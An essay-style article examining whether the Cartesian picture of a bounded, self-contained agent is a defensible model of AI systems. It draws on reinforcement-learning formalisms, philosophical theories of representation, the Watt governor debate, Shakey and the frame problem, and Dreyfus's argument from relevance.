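# Is the Cartesian picture of a self-contained agent a defensible model of AI systems?

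## What the Cartesian picture of an agent says

The Cartesian picture is the view, common in artificial intelligence (AI) and the sciences of the mind, that an agent is one bounded thing that receives inputs, represents the world inside itself and acts on its own goals. It is named after the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) but does not include his belief in an immaterial soul. Its critics come from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it), robotics, social philosophy and enactivism (the view that thinking is something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings). They argue that bodies, surroundings or shared practices are part of what makes something an agent. Defenders answer with theorems, arguments about representation, and what researchers have found inside trained networks.

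Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that the billing program crashes every 29 February and asks it to fix the bug. Ten minutes later, the agent has fixed it. One way to describe what happened treats the agent as a self-contained subject. In this description, the agent read the request, looked through the code and came to understand how the program handles dates. It suspected a function that adds a year to a date by changing only the year, which turns 29 February into a date that doesn't exist. It wanted the crash gone, so it rewrote the function, ran the tests, saw them pass and stopped.

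Another description starts from the equipment, and in it the agent looks more like one part of a larger system of tools, people and conventions. The central component is a large language model, a trained network that works as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers first set these values by making the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing, and then tune them further. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools and ends the run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes this process as a repeated cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. In the repair, the harness sent the model the request and a list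 of tools, the model produced text naming a file, and the harness opened the file and pasted its contents into the next prompt. The cycle then repeated. The repair also depended on other people. A colleague wrote the tests last spring, which settled what would count as "fixed", and the leap day came from a calendar that people agreed on long ago. The repair took effect only when a reviewer accepted it.

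An agent can be described by its function or by its construction, and both descriptions fit the same log file. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of language-model agents, say the technical literature often conflates these two related levels. By function, an agent is a goal-directed loop that perceives, tracks a task, decides, acts and adapts. By construction, a language-model agent is a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of a model and a harness, because the model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or where its long-term memory is stored.

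### The loop between agent and environment

The standard formal version of the loop comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step *t* the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, S_t, and selects an action, A_t. One step later it receives a number, the reward R_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state, S_{t+1}. The whole history is then a string:

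S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

A probability function describes the environment's half of the exchange:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{S_{t+1} = s′, R_{t+1} = r | S_t = s, A_t = a}

It gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The agent's half is its policy, the rule that maps its observations (and its goal, if someone gives it one) to an action. For the coding agent, the observations are the text in the prompt and the actions are tool calls.

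A policy doesn't specify what happens inside the agent. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, from the agent program, the concrete implementation that computes that mapping on a machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. An observer could write out that function as a table without opening the machine. Two programs could have identical tables even if one consulted a map and the other looked up stored responses.

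### Five claims

The Cartesian picture bundles five claims together.

| Claim | What it holds | For the coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary claim | One bounded thing is the agent, and the world reaches it only through inputs and outputs. | Some definite part of the set-up is the agent; the programmer and the billing code lie outside it. |
| Representation claim | Inner states that stand for things in the world explain the agent's behaviour. | Something inside stood for the faulty function, and the repair happened because of it. |
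| Internal-content claim | What those inner states mean depends only on what is inside the agent. | An exact duplicate would have inner states with the same meaning, wherever it ran. |
| Independence claim | Being an agent does not consist in relations to other agents or to social practices. | The system's being an agent owes nothing to its place among programmers and reviewers. |
| Own-goals claim | The goals and standards that guide the agent's behaviour belong to the agent itself. | A working billing program is the system's own aim, and not just the programmer's. |

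X constitutes Y if being Y consists partly in X, whereas X causally influences Y if it only helped to produce or shape Y. The philosopher John Haugeland, quoted in *Naturalizing Dasein* (Masís 2014), illustrates the difference with chess. The factory mould that shaped a plastic rook causally influenced it. But the other pieces and moves partly constitute a rook move, because pushing that piece of plastic across a board is a rook move only among them. Haugeland thought that mental states similarly get their standing from a whole that includes the individual's environment or community. This view contradicts the independence claim. The fact that people built the coding agent and human writing shaped its network does not contradict it, because these are only causal influences, which every defender of the Cartesian picture can accept.

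The same distinction appears in the debate over where a mind ends. In a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a failing memory and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. He consults it regularly and almost automatically, and they conclude that his remembering is spread over brain and notebook. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses coupling with constitution. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) reconstructs the objection, the notebook may well help cause the remembering, but it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of the remembering. A claim about constitution would need a theory of what makes any process mental. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition is a kind of causal processing that involves "nonderived content", which is roughly meaning that doesn't depend on somebody's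 interpretation, whereas the meaning of ink marks does. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends Clark and Chalmers against both parts of this criticism.

People accept some of the five claims without accepting the others. Clark and Chalmers keep mental states but move the boundary outwards. Sutton and Barto accept the boundary claim without the own-goals claim. They draw a sharp boundary but put the reward outside it, arguing that the reward defines the agent's task and so must be something the agent cannot change at will. Guo and colleagues likewise treat a language-model agent's goal as something that conditions a particular run, not as a component of the agent.

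A boundary without representations is also possible, or at least there are good candidates. Welchman (2008), in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, describes Genghis, a walking robot that Rodney Brooks built. Genghis follows people about by two rules. If any of its infrared sensors picks up body heat, it walks forward for a few seconds; if more sensors fire on the left than on the right, it takes smaller steps with its left legs, and likewise on the right. The robot has an obvious edge, and sensors and legs that cross it, but no map of the room and no model of the person. (Whether a firing heat sensor is already a small representation depends on what the word means.)

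Someone might accept the representation claim and still think that meaning depends on the surroundings. If two companies run identical copies of the coding agent, and each has a database table named "customers", the two copies can be in the same inner state. Yet it is natural to say that one copy's state is about the first company's customers and the other's is about the second's. Anyone who says so rejects the internal-content claim while still accepting the representation claim.

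An agent can also have goals of its own without being independent of other people. A nurse's aim of keeping her patients' charts properly is her own, though nobody could have that aim without hospitals and a practice of keeping charts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reviews the objections of feminist critics of Kant and John Rawls, who reject an "atomistic" self abstracted from the social relations that real agents live in. Someone can agree with these critics about the self and still think that people have goals of their own.

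Some of these claims can't be held without others. The claim that content is internal requires inner representations, and calling representations "inner" requires a boundary, even if that boundary could have been drawn elsewhere.

### How Descartes's name came to be used

Descartes argued that mind and body are "really distinct". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains that he meant each could exist without the other if God chose, not that they do exist apart. He had a clear idea of himself as a thinking thing that takes up no space, and of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He reasoned that God can make whatever people clearly understand, so a mind could exist without a body. He added that bodies always have parts and that he could find none in his mind.

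Descartes did not think that the mind steers the body as a pilot steers a ship. In a passage of the *Meditations* (1641) reproduced in Pasanek's *The "I" is not present in the body as a sailor* (2003), he argues that he and his body form a unit, because he feels pain when his body is damaged, whereas a sailor learns of damage to his ship by looking. Big Think's *How the “mind-body problem” impacts the future of AI*, which argues for a closer tie between mind and body than Descartes allowed, applies the pilot image to machines. It argues that a single trained model can pilot a thousand robot bodies at once, while a person is a body rather than the pilot of one.

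The word "Cartesian" has since drifted some way from its owner. Wheeler (2005), in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, uses "Cartesian psychology" for a set of explanatory principles which he finds deep in the assumptions of mainstream cognitive science, both in the older work on symbols and rules and in work on neural networks. Souls do not come into it. Wheeler identifies eight principles, and Masís lists them all. In paraphrase:

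1. The division between subject and object is a primary feature of a thinker's ordinary situation.
2. Representational states, and the ways in which the mind manipulates and transforms them, explain intelligence.
3. Most intelligent human action comes from general-purpose reasoning, which retrieves the representations relevant to the moment and works out from them what to do.
4. Perception is essentially inference.
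5. Action that perception guides runs in cycles of sensing, representing, planning and moving.
6. The environment typically does no more than pose problems, supply information through the senses and serve as a stage for actions planned in advance.
7. One can understand how the mind produces intelligent action without understanding the body, even if describing some sensations requires mention of bodily states.
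8. Good psychological explanations seldom need to appeal to the detailed timing of processes.

Wheeler claims that the field drifts towards the eight, though he does not say that every researcher holds them all. He says each is either an assumption nearly everyone makes or a core feature of some flagship project. One such project was Shakey, a robot from the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. It turned television images into logical statements about rooms and objects, passed these to a planning program, and converted the resulting plan into motor commands. Welchman describes the shift since Descartes as a move from two substances to two kinds of explanation, with physics explaining the world and the body, and formal logic explaining thinking. He also doubts that it matters whether Wheeler gets Descartes right, since a caricature of Descartes could have influenced the field just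 as well.

Wheeler's list only partly overlaps with the five claims. Representation appears throughout it, as does an environment that only delivers inputs and receives outputs, but the list includes nothing about other people or whose goals the agent pursues. Wheeler's own alternative draws on the German phenomenologist Martin Heidegger and on Hubert Dreyfus, Heidegger's best-known advocate among critics of AI, but it keeps a role for modest, action-oriented inner representations.

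AI researchers use the word "Cartesian" more narrowly. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* defines the term as an agent that is a separate system from its environment, with only sensory information and motor outputs crossing between them. The usual formalization has two Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment, each reading the other's output. A human being, by contrast, is a "naturalistic agent", made of atoms like the rest of the world. An anvil dropped on a person's head destroys the thing that receives sensory signals instead of just sending it one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei, a "dualistic" agent, plays a video game, seeing it only through the screen and acting on it only through the controller. Emmy, an "embedded" agent, lives inside the environment she is trying to change and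 is made of the same stuff.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes a "Cartesian dualist perspective" to a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same label to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" for the split between a language model and its harness, explicitly as an architectural label rather than a metaphysical claim.

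*Cartesian Frames* (2021) describes the division between agent and environment algebraically. A frame is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options for the agent, E is the set of options for the environment, and a · e is the possible world that results when the agent chooses a and the environment is e. In the billing bug example, A might contain "patch the date function" and "patch the calendar library", and E might contain "the fault is in the function" and "the fault is in the library". The resulting table has four outcomes, and the program still crashes in the two where the agent patches the wrong component.

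### Three readings of "model of AI systems"

Calling the Cartesian picture a model of AI systems can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The Cartesian picture can be an account of what agents are, in which case there is a fact about where the coding agent ends and whether its goals are its own, regardless of what is convenient to assume. It can also be a claim that inner representations and goals explain the system's behavior better than rival accounts do, such as those that appeal to a handful of reflexes like those of Genghis, or to the structure of the tools and tests around the system. Wheeler's Cartesian psychology is an explanatory thesis of this kind. Or the picture can be a simplification for design, which may be useful even if it is false, like treating the ground as flat when laying out a car park.

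The textbooks tend to treat the agent as a simplification. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig present it as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* similarly describes the idea that an agent has purposes as "a modeling assumption" that may or may not be appropriate.

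What counts as an objection to the Cartesian picture depends on how it is read. If agents are supposed to come with boundaries of their own, it is a problem that the boundary can be drawn in several places, but Sutton and Barto take this for granted. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment. They also allow that one complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. In an exercise about driving a car, they describe several places to draw the line. The driver's actions could be presses on the accelerator and turns of the wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches that move the limbs, or high-level choices about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free.

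## When an inner state counts as a representation

The representation claim needs a way to decide, for example, whether one of Genghis's heat sensors represents a person when it fires. Almost every part of a machine correlates with something outside it. If every such part counts as a representation, the claim is true of everything, so it explains nothing.

The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. On a street map, the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is the layout of the streets. The philosopher William Bechtel notes in *Representing Time of Day* (2011) that cognitive scientists have argued mainly about vehicles, such as whether they are language-like symbols or patterns in a neural network, while philosophers have argued mainly about how a vehicle comes to have content at all.

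### Four conditions

The philosopher Fred Dretske started his account of representation from information. A state carries information about something if the two vary together reliably, usually because one causes the other. The standard example, also used in Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, is a mercury thermometer, whose column rises and falls with the temperature. A painting of a thermometer carries no such information, because it stays the same whatever the temperature.

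Information is common, though. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information. So philosophers add a use condition, which requires the system to use the state because of the information it carries. Cells in a frog's retina fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their part of the visual field, and the frog responds to the firing in a way suited to catching a bug. Dretske's own account of use appeals to learning. As Stich summarises it, a state C already indicates some feature F, and conditioning then makes C cause a movement M because C indicates F. Indicating F thereby becomes C's function, and for Dretske that makes C a representation of F.

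William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), thinks this lets in too much. He requires a state to function recognisably as a representation, beyond being one cause in a chain. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there for that reason, but saying that the pin represents the trigger doesn't help anyone understand guns. A map meets Ramsey's standard better, because a traveller can use it to find the way only to the extent that its layout matches the ground.

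Under the use condition in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the correlation or match in structure has to explain how the system performs a task. For Shea, a task is an outcome that the system produces across varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised, such as natural selection, learning or deliberate design. Tree rings still fail this condition, but a network trained by feedback could meet it, because learning is one of the stabilising processes Shea lists.

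Representations can also be wrong. Smoke from a stage machine may mislead an audience into thinking there is a fire, without the smoke itself being mistaken. Feser (2010) retells Dretske's example of a kind of bacterium that thrives only without oxygen. In the northern hemisphere it swims towards magnetic north, which takes it away from the oxygen-rich water at the surface. A bar magnet held nearby sends it the wrong way. If the state that steers the bacterium functions to indicate oxygen-free water, that state is in error when the magnet misdirects it.

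Ruth Millikan took the appeal to function further. Suppose engineers build a detector to signal radiation leaks, but no leak ever happens and every alarm it gives is false. Millikan argued that the alarms still represent leaks, because their function is to signal them. If she is right, a representation must have the function of carrying information, but it need never carry any.

But it is unclear what the bacterium is wrong about. If its inner magnets represent the direction of the local magnetic field, the bar magnet hasn't fooled it. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this problem of indeterminacy is a leading reason people have come to think that function-based theories of content might be doomed. Bechtel appeals to the frog's behaviour to decide that its cells detect bugs rather than small moving blobs. That doesn't really settle the question, because the frog also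 snaps at small moving blobs.

The strictest condition is that an inner state can guide suitable behaviour even when the thing it stands for is absent or doesn't exist. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguishes weak stand-ins, which carry information about a thing and help to control behaviour, from strong ones, which also meet this condition. His example of a weak stand-in is a group of neurons in a rat's brain that encodes which way its head is facing. These neurons help to steer the rat, but they don't have to be able to do so when its head isn't facing the direction they encode. A person who counts the windows of a former home from memory is using a strong stand-in.

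### The centrifugal governor

The best-known test case is a device James Watt used in the eighteenth century to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the steam supply and the load varied. He connected the flywheel to an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again.

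Tim van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), proposed the governor as a better model for cognition than the digital computer. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, measures the steam pressure, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. That device would work on stored numbers that stand for speeds and pressures. Watt's device has no such steps, and van Gelder argued that it has no representations either. An equation describes how its arms move:

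d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r·dφ/dt

Here φ is the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. When the arms have settled, both rates of change are zero, and the equation reduces to cos φ = g/(l n²ω²). Each steady speed fast enough to lift the arms therefore has its own angle. Van Gelder called the intuition that the angle represents the speed misleading.

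On information, he objected that angle and speed don't even correlate properly. Except at equilibrium the arms lag behind the engine, and they are already moving the valve while they lag. Bechtel's later paper answers with a calculation by Nielsen (2010), who solved the equation for the speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(d²φ/dt² + (g/l) sin φ + r·dφ/dt) / (cos φ sin φ)]

The engine's speed at any instant can be calculated exactly from the angle of the arms, its rate of change and its acceleration. The angle alone is ambiguous, because the arms pass through the same angle on the way up and on the way down. Bechtel concludes that the vehicle of the representation is the movement of the arms as well as their position. This satisfies the information condition but makes the use condition harder to meet, because the linkage sets the valve by the angle, and nothing in the engine calculates the square root needed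 to find the speed. The valve uses only the rougher information in the angle.

The governor seems to use that information in the sense the condition requires, though only narrowly. Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the device never mention representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether the word appears. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a form that a linkage could act on. Ramsey's firing pin is still a concern, since the arms also sit between a cause and an effect. But unlike the firing pin, the arms vary by degrees, and how well the engine holds its speed depends on how closely their angle follows it.

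The governor can also go wrong in the way a representation can. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms sink as though the engine were slow, the valve opens and the engine races. The obvious explanation is that the arms registered the wrong speed. Bechtel treats the arms' ordinary lag behind the engine's speed as a smaller error of the same kind.

The governor plainly fails the absence criterion. When the engine stops, the arms hang there. They can't take up the angle for a speed the engine isn't running at in order to test a valve setting.

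Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arms' angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, and that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand for something it also changes. A speedometer needle still represents a car's speed while the driver is using it to slow down. Anthony Chemero's 2000 challenge is harder to dismiss. He accepted that one can describe the arms as representations, but asked what that description adds once we have the equations. Bechtel, following Nielsen, says that the equations already describe the content the arms carry. Describing the arms as representations also explains why Watt added them, but it gives no predictions about the engine beyond those we can get from the equations.

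Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel probably had different conceptions of representation, which would explain why neither convinced the other. The governor meets the conditions of information, use and error but not absence, so whether it counts as representational depends on whether absence is required. Alistair Isaac complains that people put too much weight on intuitions about such a simple device. He recommends considering the MONIAC instead, a computer that used flowing water to model a national economy, and argues that explaining systems like it requires identifying representations.

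### Tasks that need a stand-in

Clark's main complaint is that van Gelder's kind of example leaves out the cases that first made people believe in representations. In the governor, as in ballroom dancing or windsurfing, what the behaviour responds to is present the whole time. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Clark and Josefa Toribio called other tasks "representation-hungry". Some of these concern things that are absent, merely possible or non-existent, such as next year's holiday. Others concern abstract properties, such as being valuable. Someone picking out the valuable objects in a room can't go by shape or colour, because valuable things don't share either. In both kinds of task, nothing in front of the person can drive the behaviour directly, so something has to stand in for what is missing.

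The argument doesn't show that the stand-in must be inside the agent. Clark points out that people multiply 777 by 444 with pen and paper, and a holiday planner may rely on a calendar. A task supports the representation claim only if the agent can still do it without such aids.

Anti-representationalists reply that these tasks are a small part of intelligent behaviour, most of which is skilled coping with what is present. Clark answers that coping may itself use inner models. When a person reaches for something, signals about the arm's position take 200 to 500 milliseconds to become usable, yet the person corrects the movement within the first 70 milliseconds. Engineers handle the same problem in chemical plants by adding an emulator, a circuit that uses the last known state and the latest command to predict the feedback before it arrives. Some neuroscientific evidence suggests that the brain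 does the same. Rick Grush conjectured that the same circuit can run on its own when someone imagines a movement, which would help explain why mental rehearsal improves sporting skill.

In *Body Language*, a review of a book by Mark Rowlands, Gallagher (2007) doubts that the emulator is decoupled from anything while the person is reaching, because the emulator's prediction depends on where the arm is now, and a circuit cut off from the arm would no longer be controlling it. He is probably right about reaching. But he allows that a decoupled emulator might support imagination or memory, which are the cases Clark's stricter notion needs.

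A strong stand-in doesn't require much of a mind, either. Bechtel's example is the circadian clock, the cellular mechanism that keeps animals on a roughly 24-hour cycle even without daylight or changes in temperature. In a model proposed for fruit flies in 1990, a gene's protein enters the cell nucleus and shuts the gene down, then decays until the gene starts up again. In mammals, the central clock sits in a small region of the brain. Destroying that region abolishes the daily rhythm, and a transplant from a donor restores it. The daylight that normally sets the clock is absent in these cases, but the time of day is not, so this is a milder kind of absence than that of a holiday nobody has taken yet.

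Clark places action-oriented representations between a detailed inner model and no model at all. They describe the world in terms of what to do about it. In one robot he discusses, the inner map is also the controller, so the robot's knowledge of a location takes the form of a routine that will move it there. An action-neutral map would record where things are and leave a separate process to plan a route. It could serve many purposes, but acting on it would take extra computation. Clark suspects that fully action-neutral representations are rare in living things and go along with having a public language.

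Gallagher asks why anyone should still call states "representations" if they are short-lived, tied to the present situation and spread across brain, body and surroundings. He thinks even error can be explained without representations. When a mountain looks climbable from a distance but turns out not to be, he says the relation between body and mountain changed as the climber approached. This account seems to miss that the climber was already mistaken when setting off for the summit, before the relation had changed.

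### Dennett's intentional stance

Bechtel and Clark are both realists about representation. They think some inner states really do stand for things and that this helps explain what a system does. Daniel Dennett took a different view of belief in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

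A lectern doesn't qualify as having beliefs and desires, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help anyone predict that it will. Attributing beliefs and desires to people does help. Dennett imagined a woman who hears from her husband on the telephone that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and who asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics could make the same prediction by tracking every particle, but would miss the pattern that makes the prediction easy.

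Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what he meant by a pattern using a picture of black and white bars, 10 rows of 90 dots, with varying amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots has flipped at random, information theory gives a length of about 900 × H(p) bits for the exceptions, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits with 1% of the dots flipped and about 420 with 10%. With 50% it is 900, so using the rule no longer shortens the description. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and beliefs are real in this sense. Two observers could summarise the same person's behaviour by different beliefs, each with its own exceptions, and there might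 be no further fact about which of them was right.

Suppose two programs behave identically, but one uses a map and the other has only stored responses. On the intentional stance, they have the same beliefs, whereas a realist thinks that only the program with the map has an inner state that represents the terrain. Dennett expected anything as versatile as a person to have a rich inner organisation, but he regarded this as a discovery about how believers work, not as part of what it is to believe something.

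Haselager and colleagues (2003) took a similarly observer-centred view of the governor. They held that describing it in terms of representations may help a person understand it, even though it contains none. Bechtel replies that a controller must carry information about relevant conditions and act on that information to regulate anything, and that it does both whether or not anyone is watching.

So someone can predict the coding agent by assuming that it wants the tests to pass, and still know little about what is inside it. Clark similarly says that people certainly represent the world, but that the claim that they do so using inner representations is an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

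### A checklist for AI systems

A state that only carries information is a correlate. If it also meets the conditions of use and error, it is a weak stand-in, like the governor's arms, and if it meets the absence condition as well, it is a strong one. For a state inside an AI system, the questions are:

1. Vehicle and content: which state is the candidate, and what would it represent?
2. Information: does the state vary with that thing across many cases, or at least have the function of doing so?
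3. Use: if someone changes the state and leaves the input alone, does the behaviour change to match? Does the fit between state and thing help to explain why the system succeeds?
4. Error: can the state be wrong, and does the behaviour then go wrong in the corresponding way?
5. Absence: can the state guide suitable behaviour when the thing is missing from the current input and from any outside aid, or doesn't exist?

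## The case for intelligent action without an inner model

For some early AI systems, those five questions have easy answers, because the builders wrote the representations by hand. Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's robot, kept a store of statements in logical notation. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson 1984) describes statements that recorded which room an object was in, such as inroom(o1 r1), and others that recorded the state of a door, such as doorstatus(d1 open). Shakey's planning program used these statements to choose what to do. The statement that a door was open became false if somebody shut the door, and it stayed in the store when the camera pointed somewhere else. Anyone who thinks intelligent action needs no inner model has to explain what was wrong with building a robot this way.

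### Symbolic AI and Shakey

Shakey belonged to symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by having a computer manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) begin from the claim that an intelligent program must have a general representation of the world, which it uses to interpret its inputs. Given a goal, their program would use formal logic to find a strategy for reaching it, then follow that strategy.

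The best-known statement of the idea is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1975) put forward in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of them. It also contains processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

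The hypothesis is that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. Newell and Simon said the hypothesis could be false, and compared it with the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative claim that guides scientists' search for a kind of thing.

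The approach had some early successes. Gryz, in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, mentions Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, a program that proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The robot Shakey extended the approach from mathematics to a physical suite of rooms. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call it revolutionary that one machine perceived its world, planned how to reach a goal and acted on the plan.

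The model was at the centre of Shakey's software, and all the other routines could read and change it. The lowest routines rolled the robot forward or tilted its camera. Above them were packaged skills such as pushing a box. A planner named STRIPS searched descriptions of possible states of the world for one in which the goal held, and put together a sequence of skills that would lead to it. An executive program then ran the sequence.

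Fikes, Hart and Nilsson describe how Shakey monitored its plans as it carried them out and could react when an action had unexpected results. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, held that any robot needs such monitoring if its software can't fully model its surroundings. Shakey also had a couple of reflexes. Unless a program overrode them, it stayed still while one of its "cat-whisker" touch sensors was pressing against something.

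But the surroundings were unusually easy to model. The builders used only boxes and wedges, lit them to avoid shadows, and chose floor tiles without visible markings. They painted the objects red, grey or white. They had wanted black for the contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder.

### The frame problem

Each time Shakey moved, part of its model went out of date. The routine that moved the robot had to update its recorded position, and the builders asked what else the routine should have to update. For example, a statement that the robot was next to a box might now be false. They had the action routines update only a fixed set of basic facts. Every other statement was stored with a list of the basic facts it depended on. When a program fetched such a statement, the system checked that those facts were still in the model, and deleted the statement if they weren't.

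Shakey's builders had met a version of the frame problem, which *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) defines as how to avoid spelling out everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a robot that makes tea. Suppose its database contains these facts:

- Position(cup, cupboard)
- Position(spoon, cupboard)
- Position(teapot, table)
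- Colour(cup, white)

It also has a rule about moving things: Position(x, p) holds after Move(x, p). The robot now carries out Move(cup, table). From the rule it can infer that the cup is on the table, but it can't infer that the cup is still white or that the teapot hasn't moved. Nothing in the rule excludes the possibility that moving a cup changes colours and relocates teapots. So the programmer adds two "frame axioms":

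- Colour(y, c) holds after Move(x, p) if it held before.
- Position(y, q) holds after Move(x, p) if it held before and y is not x.

The robot can now infer that the cup is white and the teapot is on the table. It also infers that the spoon is still in the cupboard, which is false if the spoon was resting in the cup.

If most actions leave most properties unchanged, a programmer needs nearly M × N frame axioms for M actions and N properties, or almost 50,000 for 100 actions and 500 properties. Researchers wanted to replace them all with one default rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, and learning about the spoon should remove one. After much difficulty, researchers developed logics that can handle this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of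 Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Philosophers were more interested in how the robot could know that the spoon matters and the room temperature doesn't. A robot that knows as much as a person can't check every fact each time it turns a motor. Most symbolic programs used some version of what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates only the facts an action is meant to change. This is fast, but the robot loses track of the spoon because the action wasn't meant to move it.

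A programmer could try listing what is relevant to each task. The bare patch of shelf where the cup stood doesn't matter when the robot is making tea, but it is the reason for moving the cup when the robot is cleaning the cupboard. To use the right list, though, the robot has to recognise which situation it is in, and to do that it must already pick out the relevant features.

McDermott pointed out that people forget spoons too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this doesn't help a designer decide what the robot should consider and what it should ignore. Faster lookup doesn't help either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to think the two are worth looking up together.

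### The argument from relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls students from MIT's AI laboratory telling him in the 1960s that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. He came to think that relevance would defeat them. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Skilled action responds to what is relevant in a situation.
2. What is relevant depends on a background of bodily skill and shared practice.
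3. Nobody can write that background down as a set of facts.
4. So a system that works from stored facts will fail outside the narrow situations its designers prepared it for.

For the first step, he describes a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom and attends to the marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher doesn't check whether writing "open windows" on the board has affected the windows. On this account, the frame problem doesn't arise for someone familiar with classrooms, so people don't need a method for solving it.

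The second step comes from Heidegger. Marvin Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus answered that "used for hammering" is just another fact. Storing it leaves out how hammers relate to nails and to building things, and the skill of swinging one. What people notice depends on their needs, their body size, how they move and the culture they grew up in.

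The third step is the hardest to establish. Minsky proposed data structures called frames (unrelated to frame axioms), each listing what normally matters in a typical situation such as a child's birthday party. Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. If it needs another frame for that, it also needs a way to choose that frame, and so on without end.

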